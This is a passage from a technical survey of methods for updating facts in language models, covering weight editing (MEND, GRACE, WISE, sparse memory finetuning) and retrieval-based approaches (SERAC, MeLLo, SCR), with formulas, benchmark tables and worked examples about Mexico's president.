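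Other results are more favorable to tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two models, LLaDA and Dream, that generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing indicated. These correlations compare layers, so they do not contradict the finding about individual facts. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing the layers of Gemma 3 that tracing selected was slightly more reliable than editing the last three layers (95.2 versus 94.8 percent). The gain was larger on a harder test of generalization, from 70.9 to 75.0, but the result on the corresponding test of locality got worse.

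Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) describes tracing six models and editing the six adjacent layers with the largest total effect in each. In Qwen3, the layer with the largest effect moved from 8 to 14 after instruction tuning, so layers chosen for a base model may not suit the assistant built on it. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses tracing for general rules. In GPT-J, layers 2 to 4 mattered most for a rule's formula and its description in words, and layers 13 to 15 for particular instances of the rule, so the method edits both groups of layers.

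Averaging tracing results over many facts seems a reasonable way to pick a range of layers to try. The evidence does not support using tracing to choose a layer for each fact. A developer can find the best layer more directly by making test edits at several layers and measuring the results.

### Editing whole passages

ROME and its successors need each fact to be given as a subject, a relation and a short answer. Much of what a developer might want to add, such as a paragraph about a politician's career, doesn't fit this form. *Everything is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnKE, a method for such free text.

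They first ran MEMIT from different starting layers, found that success hardly changed, and concluded that models do not store knowledge in particular layers. The objection above applies to this inference, because a successful edit shows that a developer can write a fact to a layer, not that the model had stored it there. In another experiment, more relevant to free text, reliability fell from 74.8 to 37.6 percent when MEMIT edited the last token of the question instead of the last token of the subject. A question about a long passage often has no single subject to locate, so a method for such questions has to work at the question's last token.

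UnKE therefore edits there, and it changes a whole transformer layer, attention included. It first searches for a vector $h^*$ at the end of the question, in the output of layer 7, that leads the model to generate the entire target text. It then trains the weights of that layer by gradient descent to minimize

$$\sum_{x\in S}\lVert f(x)-f_0(x)\rVert^2+\sum_{x\in Q}\lVert f(x)-f_0(x)\rVert^2+\lVert f(q)-h^*\rVert^2$$

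Here $f_0$ and $f$ are the layer's outputs before and after the edit. $S$ contains tokens from sample texts that stand in for the pretraining data, $Q$ contains the earlier tokens of the question, and $q$ is its last token. The second term matters because $h^*$ was found on the assumption that the vectors at earlier tokens would stay the same. Without it, the similarity of the generated text to the target fell from 99.6 to 21.2.

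The researchers built UnKEBench, a test that scores whole generated answers. One score uses a separate model to compare the meaning of the answer with that of the target text. BLEU measures shared word sequences. FactScore measures whether answers to smaller questions about the passage are right. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B Chat, with each edit starting from the original weights. In the first two columns, the second number is for a rephrased question.

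| Method | Similar meaning | BLEU | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 75.9 / 74.5 | 35.8 / 33.2 | 26.4 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 88.1 / 84.6 | 74.8 / 67.8 | 34.5 |
| UnKE | 99.6 / 93.1 | 98.6 / 76.9 | 42.5 |
| Text in the prompt, weights unchanged | 86.8 / 85.2 | 34.2 / 31.6 | 94.6 |

A model edited with UnKE reproduces the passage almost word for word when asked the question used for the edit. Three annotators rated its answers 4.8 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.4 for ROME, though on only 36 samples per method. On short facts, UnKE reached 94.3 percent reliability and ROME 77.9 percent, but UnKE changed more of the answers that should have stayed the same.

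Its FactScore is only 42.5, so the model can use little of the recited text when a question asks for one detail, much like the models that could recite a single biography but not answer questions about it. With the passage in the prompt, the model repeats less of the wording but gets nearly all the details right. Deng and colleagues liken this to "cheating", because the model's own knowledge stays the same. For a developer who needs correct answers, putting the passage in the prompt was by far the better method as measured by FactScore.

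## Trained editors and added memory modules

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate each weight change from a fixed formula. A developer can instead train a second network once and use it to produce the weight changes for many later edits. Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and store new facts in added parts of the model. Their success depends largely on the rule for when an added part takes effect.

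### MEND

Fine-tuning a model on a single fact changes the weights directly along the gradient of the loss. As in the comparison with ROME, the change often fails to carry over to rephrasings of the fact or alters other answers. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, which trains a small editor network to modify the gradient before it is used to update the weights.

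The gradient for a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries, too many for a small network to take as input. But these entries follow a simple pattern. If the matrix $W$ receives a vector $u$, the weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only by contributing $W_{ij}u_j$ to output $i$. Its derivative is therefore $\delta_i u_j$, where $\delta_i$ is the effect of output $i$ on the loss. For one token, the whole gradient is

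$$\nabla_W L=\delta u^\top$$

This matrix has rank one, and the 20,000 numbers in $\delta$ and $u$ describe it completely. The editor network $g$ takes these two vectors and returns two new ones, which give the edit:

$$(\tilde u,\tilde\delta)=g(u,\delta),\qquad W'=W-\alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^\top$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned step size. For text with several tokens, MEND modifies each token's pair of vectors separately and adds up the results.

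The two-dimensional example used for ROME shows how the editor can reduce the side effects of a plain gradient step. $W$ is the identity matrix, and the output for $(1,1)$ should move to $(2,0)$. With $u=(1,1)$, $\delta=(-1,1)$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the plain gradient step achieves this but also moves the output for $(1,0)$ to $(1.5,-0.5)$. If the editor returns $\tilde u=(0.2,1.8)$, the output for $(1,1)$ still moves to $(2,0)$, but the output for $(1,0)$ moves only to $(1.1,-0.1)$. MEND has to learn this protection from examples, whereas ROME gets it for common keys from its matrix $C$.

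Each training example contains a question with its new answer, a rephrasing $x'$ with answer $y'$, and an unrelated input $x_{\text{loc}}$. The software makes the edit and then adjusts the editor to lower

$$-c\,\log p_{W'}(y'\mid x')+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_W(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\big\|\,p_{W'}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\big)$$

The first term rewards generalization and the second rewards locality, with $c=0.1$ setting the balance.

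Mitchell and colleagues combined reliability and generalization into one score. When GPT-J was edited to produce chosen continuations of Wikipedia passages, MEND scored 0.88 and fine-tuning 0.80, and MEND did about a quarter as much damage to the model's predictions on other text. On question answering with the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, MEND's lead over fine-tuning was smaller, at 0.89 to 0.87. In a 139-million-parameter model, MEND's score fell from 0.98 for one edit to 0.89 for 25 edits made at once and 0.67 for 125.

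In one of the paper's examples, an edit changed a small T5 model's answer for the president of Mexico from Enrique Peña Nieto to López Obrador, as intended. The edited model then also named López Obrador as Mexico's vice president, an office that does not exist.

### Training an editor on consequences

MEND is trained to answer rephrased questions about a fact, but not questions about its consequences. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) replaces the rephrased questions with questions about consequences. For the fact that Keir Starmer became prime minister of the UK, one such question is what year the prime minister was born. *PropMEND* also computes the initial gradient over the whole sentence stating the fact, so the fact does not have to be written as a question and answer.

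PropMEND was tested on RippleEdit, a set of questions about the consequences of edits, with a Llama 3.2 model of 1 billion parameters. Many answers appear word for word in the edited sentence, so a model can get them right by copying. On questions whose answers do not appear there, the unedited model scored 9.2 percent, the best earlier editing method (MEMIT) 12.7 and PropMEND 22.4. The unedited model also scored 22.4 percent when given the fact in its prompt. But PropMEND also raised the score on questions whose answers should have stayed the same, from 27.7 to 35.4 percent where the answer was not in the edited sentence. The new facts cannot explain that rise. The editor may have learned something general about answering this dataset's questions, which could also account for part of the gain from 9.2 to 22.4 percent.

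Liu and colleagues then built a cleaner test. Each new fact links an invented person or company to well-known things. For example, one fact is that Adam Jacobson was born in the US, and the model must name the currency of the country where he was born. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The larger editor has 3.4 billion parameters instead of 163 million and was trained on 30,000 examples instead of 4,000.

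| Test questions | Unedited | MEMIT | PropMEND | PropMEND, larger editor | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities and relations from the editor's training | 8.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 98.5 | 63.1 |
| New entities | 6.8 | 16.1 | 34.7 | 42.2 | 59.4 |
| New relations | 10.5 | 13.9 | 33.3 | 42.9 | 58.6 |
| New entities and new relations | 9.1 | 9.6 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 51.9 |

The training questions matter most. Training a version that edits fewer layers on rephrasings instead lowered its score in the first row from 56.7 to 10.6. The larger editor does almost perfectly on familiar entities and relations, but no better than the smaller one when both are new. It seems to have learned how to connect particular relations, such as a country's currency, more than how to connect facts in general. The experiments cover only single edits.

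### Turning a document into an adapter

A trained network can also produce weight changes for a whole document. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adapter*, did this for two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Llama 2. The frozen model reads the document and produces a vector $h_m$ for each token $m$ at every layer. For each weight matrix it adapts, the generator then computes

$$S=A_2\Big(\sum_m h_m h_m^\top\Big)B_1,\qquad \Delta W=A_1\,\mathrm{norm}(S)\,B_2$$

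The matrices $A_1$, $A_2$, $B_1$ and $B_2$ are learned in training and stay the same for every document. The sum resembles the linear memory described for feed-forward layers, with each token adding one rank-one matrix. When more text arrives, the software adds the new tokens' matrices to $S$, whose dimensions stay the same. The normalization drops the smallest singular values of $S$ and sets the rest to 1, because otherwise the adapted layer's outputs tend to explode or vanish.

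Chen and colleagues trained the generator to make the model both reproduce and continue a text. When they trained it for reproduction alone, the adapted models memorized text but became much worse at predicting what came next. On StreamingQA, a set of questions about news articles, the adapted model scored 31.5 F1 (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) when given 32,000 tokens of articles. A fine-tuned model scored 19.5, but it had trained only on questions about other articles. Continued pretraining on the relevant articles is a fairer comparison, and the adapter beat it in most cases, especially with fewer than 8,000 tokens. In a test on personal details from earlier conversations, the adapter scored 40.2, compared with 66.0 for a model with the full conversations in its prompt and 8.1 for a model with neither the adapter nor the conversations.

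*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains its network by context distillation, so that a model with the generated LoRA answers as it would with the document in its prompt. Ordinary context distillation needs a separate training run for each document, whereas Doc-to-LoRA is trained once, on about 3.2 million texts, and then turns a document into a rank-8 LoRA in less than a second. It splits long documents into pieces and joins the resulting adapters, so a document in four pieces gets a LoRA of rank 32.

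On SQuAD, a test of short answers from Wikipedia passages, Gemma 2 2B with this method reached 82.5 percent of the score it gets with the passage in its prompt. On a 100-question sample the method reached 87 percent, while ordinary context distillation with 100 generated questions per passage reached 65 percent and took over ten minutes per passage. On longer documents, the method reached 86 percent of the in-prompt score on one test but only 48 and 53 percent on two others, and ordinary distillation did slightly better on one of those two.

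The adapter also affects questions unrelated to the document. Charakorn and colleagues generated a LoRA from the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and asked SQuAD questions without their passages. The model scored 0.201 with that sentence in the prompt but only 0.096 with the adapter, although the sentence contains no facts that could conflict with the answers. Ordinary distillation caused no such loss. The researchers suspect the loss occurs because they trained their network only on questions about the document. Until someone fixes this, a developer would have to load the adapter only for relevant questions, which again requires a routing rule.

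### GRACE: stored keys with a radius

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) attaches a list of edits to one layer of a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each entry has a key $k_i$, a value $v_i$ and a radius $\epsilon_i$. The key is the vector that enters the layer at the last token of the edited prompt. The value is a vector trained for 100 steps of gradient descent to make the rest of the model produce the new answer. GRACE works like a retrieval system that stores vectors instead of text.

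For a later question, let $h$ be the vector entering the layer at the last token and $k_i$ the nearest key. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}v_i & \text{if } \lVert h-k_i\rVert<\epsilon_i\\ f(h) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the original layer. A question within the radius gets the stored value, and any other question goes through the model as before.

This rule can wrongly apply an edit to a question outside the edit's scope, or fail to apply it to a rephrasing of the edited question. Suppose the developer has stored "Claudia Sheinbaum" as the answer to "Who is the president of Mexico?", and four questions lie at the following invented distances from the key.

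| Question | Distance | Answer with radius 1 | Answer with radius 4 | Answer with radius 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the president of Mexico? | 0 | Sheinbaum | Sheinbaum | Sheinbaum |
| Who is Mexico's president now? | 2 | López Obrador (wrong) | Sheinbaum | Sheinbaum |
| Who was president of Mexico in 2020? | 3 | López Obrador | Sheinbaum (wrong) | Sheinbaum (wrong) |
| Which politician currently holds Mexico's presidency? | 5 | López Obrador (wrong) | López Obrador (wrong) | Sheinbaum |

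No radius gets all four right, because the question about 2020 lies closer to the key than one of the rephrasings does. To fix this, the layer would have to place questions with the same answer closer together.

GRACE adjusts its radii as corrections arrive. If a new edit falls near an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius. If the answer differs, it adds a new key and sets both radii to half the distance between them. If the Sheinbaum key had a radius of 4, correcting the 2020 question would shrink it to 1.5. The question at distance 2, which the model had answered correctly, would then fall outside that radius.

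In the main experiment, Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 zsRE edits one after another in a T5 model with 60 million parameters. F1 on the edited questions rose from 0.31 to 0.96, while F1 on the model's original test fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. With ordinary fine-tuning, the two scores ended at 0.82 and 0.56. The edits needed 137 keys, because nearby questions with the same answer can share one. When the researchers corrected whole sentences in a GPT-2 model, nearly every edit needed its own key.

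GRACE also changes each answer in isolation. Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that editing a model to name COVID as the latest pandemic in the US would not make it name swine flu as the second-to-last.

### WISE: a copied layer with a router

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, store edits in a copy of the second feed-forward matrix of one layer, in the later part of the model. The original matrix $W$ stays unchanged, and gradient descent writes the edits into the copy $W_s$. When a question arrives with the key $k(x)$ at that layer, WISE computes how far the two matrices' outputs differ:

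$$\Delta(x)=\lVert (W_s-W)\,k(x)\rVert$$

If $\Delta(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the model uses $W_s$; otherwise it uses $W$. The threshold is the lowest $\Delta$ of any edited question. Suppose it is 12. A question about Mexico's president that scores 15 goes through the copy, $W_s$, and the model answers "Sheinbaum". A question about France that scores 4 goes through the original matrix, $W$. A rephrasing of an edited question that scores 11 also goes through $W$, so the model does not apply the edit.

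Training on the new answers alone does not guarantee such a gap, so WISE adds a routing loss for each pair of an edited question $x_e$ and an unrelated question $x_u$:

$$\max(0,\Delta(x_u)-a)+\max(0,b-\Delta(x_e))+\max\big(0,c-(\Delta(x_e)-\Delta(x_u))\big)$$

The loss is zero when unrelated questions score below $a$, edited questions score above $b$, and the two scores differ by at least $c$. To keep edits from overwriting one another, WISE also divides them into groups, uses each group to train a random subset of the copy's entries, and merges the results.

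Wang and colleagues made zsRE edits to Llama 2 7B one after another, but the version of MEMIT in the table makes them in batches. Each cell gives reliability, generalization and locality. These scores do not measure how well the models generate answers freely.

| Method | 1 edit | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.95 / 0.93 / 0.98 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| MEMIT, in batches | 0.84 / 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.76 / 0.68 / 0.85 | 0.69 / 0.65 / 0.62 |
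| GRACE | 0.99 / 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.15 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.08 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.98 / 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.72 / 1.00 |

MEND destroyed the model within 100 edits, probably because its editor had trained only on the original weights and each edit moves the model further from them. GRACE retained nearly every edit but failed on most rephrasings. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the last token's vector represents meaning poorly in models that generate text from left to right. The original GRACE experiments with T5, which has a separate encoder for the question, showed better generalization to rephrasings. GRACE's result also depends on the radius, and its perfect locality suggests that a larger radius might have covered more rephrasings.

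WISE made fewer errors of this kind, but its router also gives up some reliability and generalization to improve locality. Without the routing loss, locality after 1,000 edits fell from 1.00 to 0.72, while reliability rose from 0.77 to 0.84 and generalization from 0.72 to 0.79. Routing mistakes also matter more with several copied matrices. After 3,000 edits, a version that always chose the right matrix averaged 0.82 on the three measures, compared with 0.73 for the real router.

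The perfect locality scores, like MEMIT's zsRE scores, come from a weak test. The unrelated questions are taken from Natural Questions and rarely resemble an edited fact as closely as "Who was president of Mexico in 2020?" does.

### Sparse memory finetuning

GRACE and WISE choose between edited and original behavior. A memory layer, which replaces the feed-forward part of one transformer layer, has no such switch. It contains a large table of slots, each with a key and a value. For every token, the layer turns the token's vector $x$ into a query $q(x)$, finds the set $I$ of slots whose keys match best, and computes

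$$y=\sum_{i\in I}s_i v_i,\qquad s=\mathrm{softmax}(K_I\,q(x))$$

$K_I$ contains the selected keys, and the weights $s_i$ determine how much each value $v_i$ contributes. The 1.3-billion-parameter model in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) has a table with 1 million slots, and each of four parallel lookups reads 32 of them.

Since each token uses so few slots, training on a new fact could in principle leave most of the memory alone. But some slots serve general purposes, such as grammar, and changing them would damage unrelated answers. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words typical of a document:

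$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ counts how often the new batch of text reads slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of sample batches from ordinary pretraining text, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches that read the slot. With 1,000 sample batches, a slot that receives 2 percent of the new batch's reads scores 0 if every sample batch also reads it, while a slot that receives 0.1 percent scores about 0.0046 if 9 sample batches read it. The method trains the values of the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

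To teach the model about Sheinbaum, a developer would fill a batch with paraphrases of the sentence and train perhaps 500 slots. The model should then read many of those slots when it answers a rephrased question, and few when it answers a question about France. Both routing errors can still occur, but to varying degrees, because the model may read only some of the changed slots.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts from the quiz dataset TriviaQA in sequence, then measured how far its F1 on Natural Questions had fallen. Full fine-tuning lowered it by 89 percent, LoRA by 71 percent and sparse memory finetuning by 11 percent. The sparse method taught the model at least as many of the new facts as the other two. In a second experiment, the models learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages that the researchers had expanded with Active Reading. All three methods reached similar accuracy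 on questions about the passages, but the sparse method again caused much less forgetting. Forgetting increased when the researchers chose memory slots only by how often the model read them on the new text, without comparing this with how often it read them on pretraining text.

Part of the advantage came from the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. A simpler optimizer reduced forgetting for the sparse method but not for the others, so the researchers used the best optimizer for each method. The sparse method still forgot less when all the methods used the same optimizer. None of the methods used replay, which would probably have helped full fine-tuning and LoRA.

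The model in these experiments had a memory layer from the start of pretraining, but most existing models have none. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already pretrained models and again reports fast learning with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged mathematical reasoning. It also tests scoring slots by KL divergence instead of TF-IDF. The KL score preserved more old knowledge when the new text gave only a weak training signal.

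### What the methods cost

The table compares the costs that the papers report. The models and hardware differ, so the times give only a rough idea.

| Method and year | Training before the first update | Work per update | Added storage | Added cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND, 2021 | Editor network, under a day on one GPU | 0.01 seconds in a batch of 10,000 | None | None |
| GRACE, 2022 | None | 0.13 seconds | Two vectors and a radius per key | 32 percent more time |
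| WISE, 2024 | None | Gradient descent on a copied matrix | 0.64 percent more parameters | About 3 percent more time |
| Generative Adapter, 2024 | Generator with 500 million parameters | One reading of the text | 32 million numbers per adapter | Almost none |
| PropMEND, 2025 | Editor with 163 million parameters | About 2 seconds | None | None |
| Sparse memory finetuning, 2025 | Pretraining with a memory layer | Gradient steps on selected slots | About 1 billion numbers, fixed | One lookup per token |
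| Doc-to-LoRA, 2026 | Generator with 309 million parameters | Under 1 second | A rank-8 LoRA per piece of text | Almost none |

A trained editor is most useful when a developer makes many updates to the same model. Meng and colleagues found that 10,000 edits to GPT-J took 98 seconds with MEND and 12.3 hours with ROME. But an editor or generator works only with the model it was trained with, so a developer who switches to a newer model has to train another. GRACE and WISE need no such preparation. GRACE's slowdown was measured on a very small model and stayed constant up to about 4,500 keys. Searching the keys would probably slow a larger model proportionally less, because the other layers take up more of the time.

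The methods also differ in how easily a developer can withdraw an update. Deleting a GRACE key removes one edit, and unloading a generated adapter removes the knowledge from one document. WISE merges its edits into a shared matrix, and sparse memory finetuning can change the same slot for several facts, so neither can cleanly remove a single fact.

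## Retrieving facts when the model answers

With retrieval augmentation, a developer can update a model's answer about who is president of Mexico by adding a news report to a document collection. The update works only if a search finds the report when a user asks and the model uses it.

### From documents to an answer

A typical pipeline has five steps.

1. Software splits the documents into passages ("chunks") of a few hundred words. Neighboring chunks usually overlap, so that a sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one of them.
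2. An embedding model, a network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, turns each chunk into a vector. The software stores these vectors in an index.
3. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the index returns the $k$ most similar chunks.
4. The software places these chunks in the prompt, in front of the question.
5. The language model answers.

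The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector $q$ and the chunk's vector $d$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors can have thousands of entries, but this invented example uses vectors with three. Suppose "Who is the president of Mexico?" becomes $(2,2,1)$ and the collection holds three passages.

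| Passage | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Andrés Manuel López Obrador became president of Mexico on December 1, 2018. | (2, 2, 0) | 0.94 |
| Claudia Sheinbaum became president of Mexico on October 1, 2024. | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 |
| Mexico City lies about 2,240 meters above sea level. | (2, −1, 2) | 0.44 |

For the second passage, the product in the numerator is 8 and both vectors have length 3, which gives 8/9. With $k=2$, the prompt contains both passages about presidents, and the model can infer from the dates that Sheinbaum holds the office. With $k=1$, the prompt contains only the outdated passage.

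Many systems add a reranker, a second network that reads the question and a chunk together and scores how well they match. Reranking is more accurate than comparing separate vectors for the question and the chunk, but it is too slow to run on a whole collection. For example, *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) retrieved 20 chunks by similarity and kept the 4 that the reranker scored highest.

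### SERAC: a classifier that decides when a fact applies

A developer with a list of corrected facts can store one short text for each. The system then has to decide which questions each fact applies to, the problem that GRACE handles with a radius and WISE with a threshold. The team behind MEND trained a separate network for this decision. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, call their system SERAC. It computes

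$$\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases}h(z^*,x) & \text{if } g(z^*,x)\ge 0.5\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For each stored edit, the scope classifier $g$ estimates the probability that question $x$ falls within the edit's scope, and $z^*$ is the edit with the highest estimate. If that estimate is at least 0.5, a small "counterfactual model" $h$ takes $z^*$ and $x$ as input and produces the answer. Otherwise the original model $f$ answers.

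Suppose the memory contains "Who is the president of Mexico? Claudia Sheinbaum". A rephrased question might score 0.9 and go to $h$, while a question about France might score 0.05 and go to $f$. "Who was president of Mexico in 2020?" should also go to $f$, although it shares most of its words with the edit. The classifier learns these distinctions from edit-question pairs labeled as in or out of scope.

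The faster version of the classifier embeds the edit and the question separately and treats $e^{-\text{distance}^2}$ as the probability. A threshold of 0.5 therefore means a radius of about 0.83 around every edit. Unlike GRACE, which measures distances between the language model's own vectors, SERAC trains its vectors so that questions within an edit's scope lie close to that edit.

Mitchell and colleagues tested ten edits at a time on a T5 model with 770 million parameters. The questions included reversed and true/false versions of each fact, along with similar questions that the edit should not affect. SERAC answered 91.3 percent of the in-scope questions correctly and changed 2.8 percent of the answers that should have stayed the same. The figures for MEND were 47.8 and 25.5 percent. When the researchers kept the classifier but gave the retrieved edit to the T5 model instead of $h$, accuracy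 dropped to 27.8 percent. The T5 model had been fine-tuned to answer questions without passages, which probably explains why it made so little use of the text. Current instruction-tuned models read passages much better, and the later methods described below have no counterpart to $h$.

Most of SERAC's mistakes came from the classifier. It recognized 98.5 percent of simple rephrasings but only 85.5 percent of the harder in-scope questions, although $h$ answered 98.7 percent of those harder questions correctly when given the edit. The classifier had particular trouble with numbers. In a fact-checking test where two claims may differ only in whether they report 105,000 or 111,000 deaths, it rejected 70.6 percent of the closely related but out-of-scope claims.

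SERAC also consults only one edit per question, so it cannot combine two stored facts.

### MeLLo: splitting a question into steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced MeLLo, a method for answering questions that depend on a chain of facts, such as "In which city was the president of Mexico born?" MeLLo stores each edit as a sentence and uses only prompts, with no extra training.

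1. The model writes a first subquestion, "Who is the president of Mexico?", and a tentative answer from its weights, "López Obrador".
2. A retriever finds the stored sentence closest to the subquestion: "The president of Mexico is Claudia Sheinbaum."
3. The model checks whether this sentence contradicts its tentative answer. It does, so the model changes the answer to "Claudia Sheinbaum".
4. The model writes the next subquestion, "Where was Claudia Sheinbaum born?", and answers "Mexico City" from its weights. The retriever returns the sentence about the presidency again, because the memory holds nothing closer. There is no contradiction this time, so the answer stands.

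The method thus combines a new fact from the memory with an old one from the weights.

Zhong and colleagues tested it on chains of two to four facts, with either invented edits or real changes from 2021 to 2023. The table gives the percentage of chains for which the model correctly answered at least one of three phrasings of the question. The column headings give the number of chains whose edits the model had to handle at once.

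| Method and model | Invented edits, 1 chain | Invented edits, 3,000 chains | Real changes, 1 chain | Real changes, 1,868 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 11.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| MeLLo, GPT-J | 38.9 | 14.2 | 85.9 | 30.7 |
| MeLLo, GPT-3.5 | 52.1 | 30.9 | 91.1 | 85.5 |

MeLLo's accuracy falls as the memory grows because an irrelevant sentence is more likely to be the closest match. The invented edits are also harder because one chain can contain up to four of them, while each chain with a real change contains one. If a retriever finds each relevant sentence 90 percent of the time, it finds all four only 66 percent of the time. The stronger model loses much less accuracy on the real changes, which suggests that clearer subquestions and better checks can make up for some retrieval errors.

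### Selective Contextual Reasoning

SERAC needs a trained classifier, but Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), introduced in *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025), gives the classifier's job to the language model itself. A retriever first ranks the stored facts by cosine similarity to the question. The model is then prompted to return the fact that matches what the question is about, or to reply that none is relevant. If it picks a fact, a second prompt gives it that fact along with the question. Otherwise, it receives only the question.

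He and colleagues recommend against changing weights for small updates. They argue that a collection of updates will rarely include every consequence of a new fact, but that a model given the fact in its prompt can infer many of them from what it learned in training.

A follow-up, *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* by He, Song and colleagues (2025), compares SCR with weight edits under stricter conditions than most editing papers use. The models had to write out their answers, and a larger model judged whether each was right. The table gives percentages for 100 zsRE facts, edited one at a time in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters.

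| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Portability | Unrelated questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 42.0 | 18.0 | 3.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 24.0 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| GRACE | 31.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 15.5 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 15.5 |

The last column, which He and colleagues call locality, measures accuracy on unrelated questions. If it measured locality, the unedited model would score 100 instead of 15.5.

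SCR leads by a wide margin, and the gap grows over long series of edits. But it can reduce accuracy on unrelated questions. With a different set of facts in the memory, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on these questions fell from 29.7 percent without SCR to 11.6 percent with it, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell only from 30.2 to 28.4 percent. The older model probably accepted irrelevant facts more often at the selection step, so the method depends on a model that can judge relevance.

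### When the search misses the right passage

A search can fail because of how software split the document into chunks. A chunk that reads "She took office on October 1, 2024" names neither Sheinbaum nor Mexico, so its vector may be far from the question's. A search can also fail when the user and the document use different terms.

He and colleagues also tested a method that always receives the right fact without a search, which gives a rough idea of how much such failures lower accuracy. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B reached 49.2 percent portability with this method and 32.9 percent with SCR. The prompts differ, so the search may not account for the whole gap. Even with the right fact, the model answered fewer than half of these questions correctly.

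Placing all the available text in the prompt would avoid the need to search it. However, *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) reports that retrieval consistently did better on questions about facts that change over time, because it left out irrelevant text. Both approaches handled outdated passages poorly and sometimes did worse than the same model without any passages.

Multi-hop questions, which require a chain of facts, cause a more systematic failure. The question "In which city was Mexico's president born?" does not contain Sheinbaum's name, so a single search will tend to return passages about the presidency or Mexican cities, and her biography may rank too low to reach the prompt. Searching in steps, as MeLLo does, solves this only if the model generates a subquestion to find the missing name. If its first subquestion is "Where was López Obrador born?", the model has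 already used the outdated name, and no later search will correct it.

*Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) addresses cases where the reasoning skips the edited fact. The method stores each fact in memory with a simple question it answers, such as "Who is the president of Mexico?", so it can match a subquestion to another question instead of to a statement.

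Search agents, such as ChatGPT with its search tool, repeat the same cycle on the live web. The model can then recover from a poor first search, but each round takes time and can introduce new mistakes.

### When old and new passages disagree

A document collection usually keeps its older pages, and similarity does not show which page is current. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found, on 98 labeled pairs of statements, that statements contradicting the original fact had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to it, while statements repeating it had 0.80. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because "The president of Mexico is López Obrador" and "The president of Mexico is Claudia Sheinbaum" differ only in the name.

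The paper also compares ordinary retrieval with a memory that accounts for whether facts are still valid. On questions about changing facts, ordinary retrieval answered 20 to 47 percent correctly, while the time-aware memory answered 95 to 100 percent correctly. On facts that do not change, the two did about equally well.

A reranker could in principle solve the problem by putting current passages first. *FRESCO* (2026) is a benchmark that tests this ability on entities with at least two dated values for some fact since January 2020. Its passages come from successive versions of Wikipedia pages and support either the latest value or an earlier one. A good reranker has to rank the current passages above the outdated ones, even though both are equally relevant to the topic.

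Another solution is to store only the current value. SKEME, introduced in *FAME* (Zeng, Shan et al., 2024), extracts the main entity from a question and looks up facts about it in a local copy of a structured database such as Wikidata. When an update gives a new value for the same subject and relation, SKEME overwrites the old one. This prevents the conflict, but it also removes the value needed to answer questions about the past, such as "Who was president of Mexico in 2020?" Storing each value with start and end dates would support questions about both the past and the present.

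### When the passage contradicts the weights

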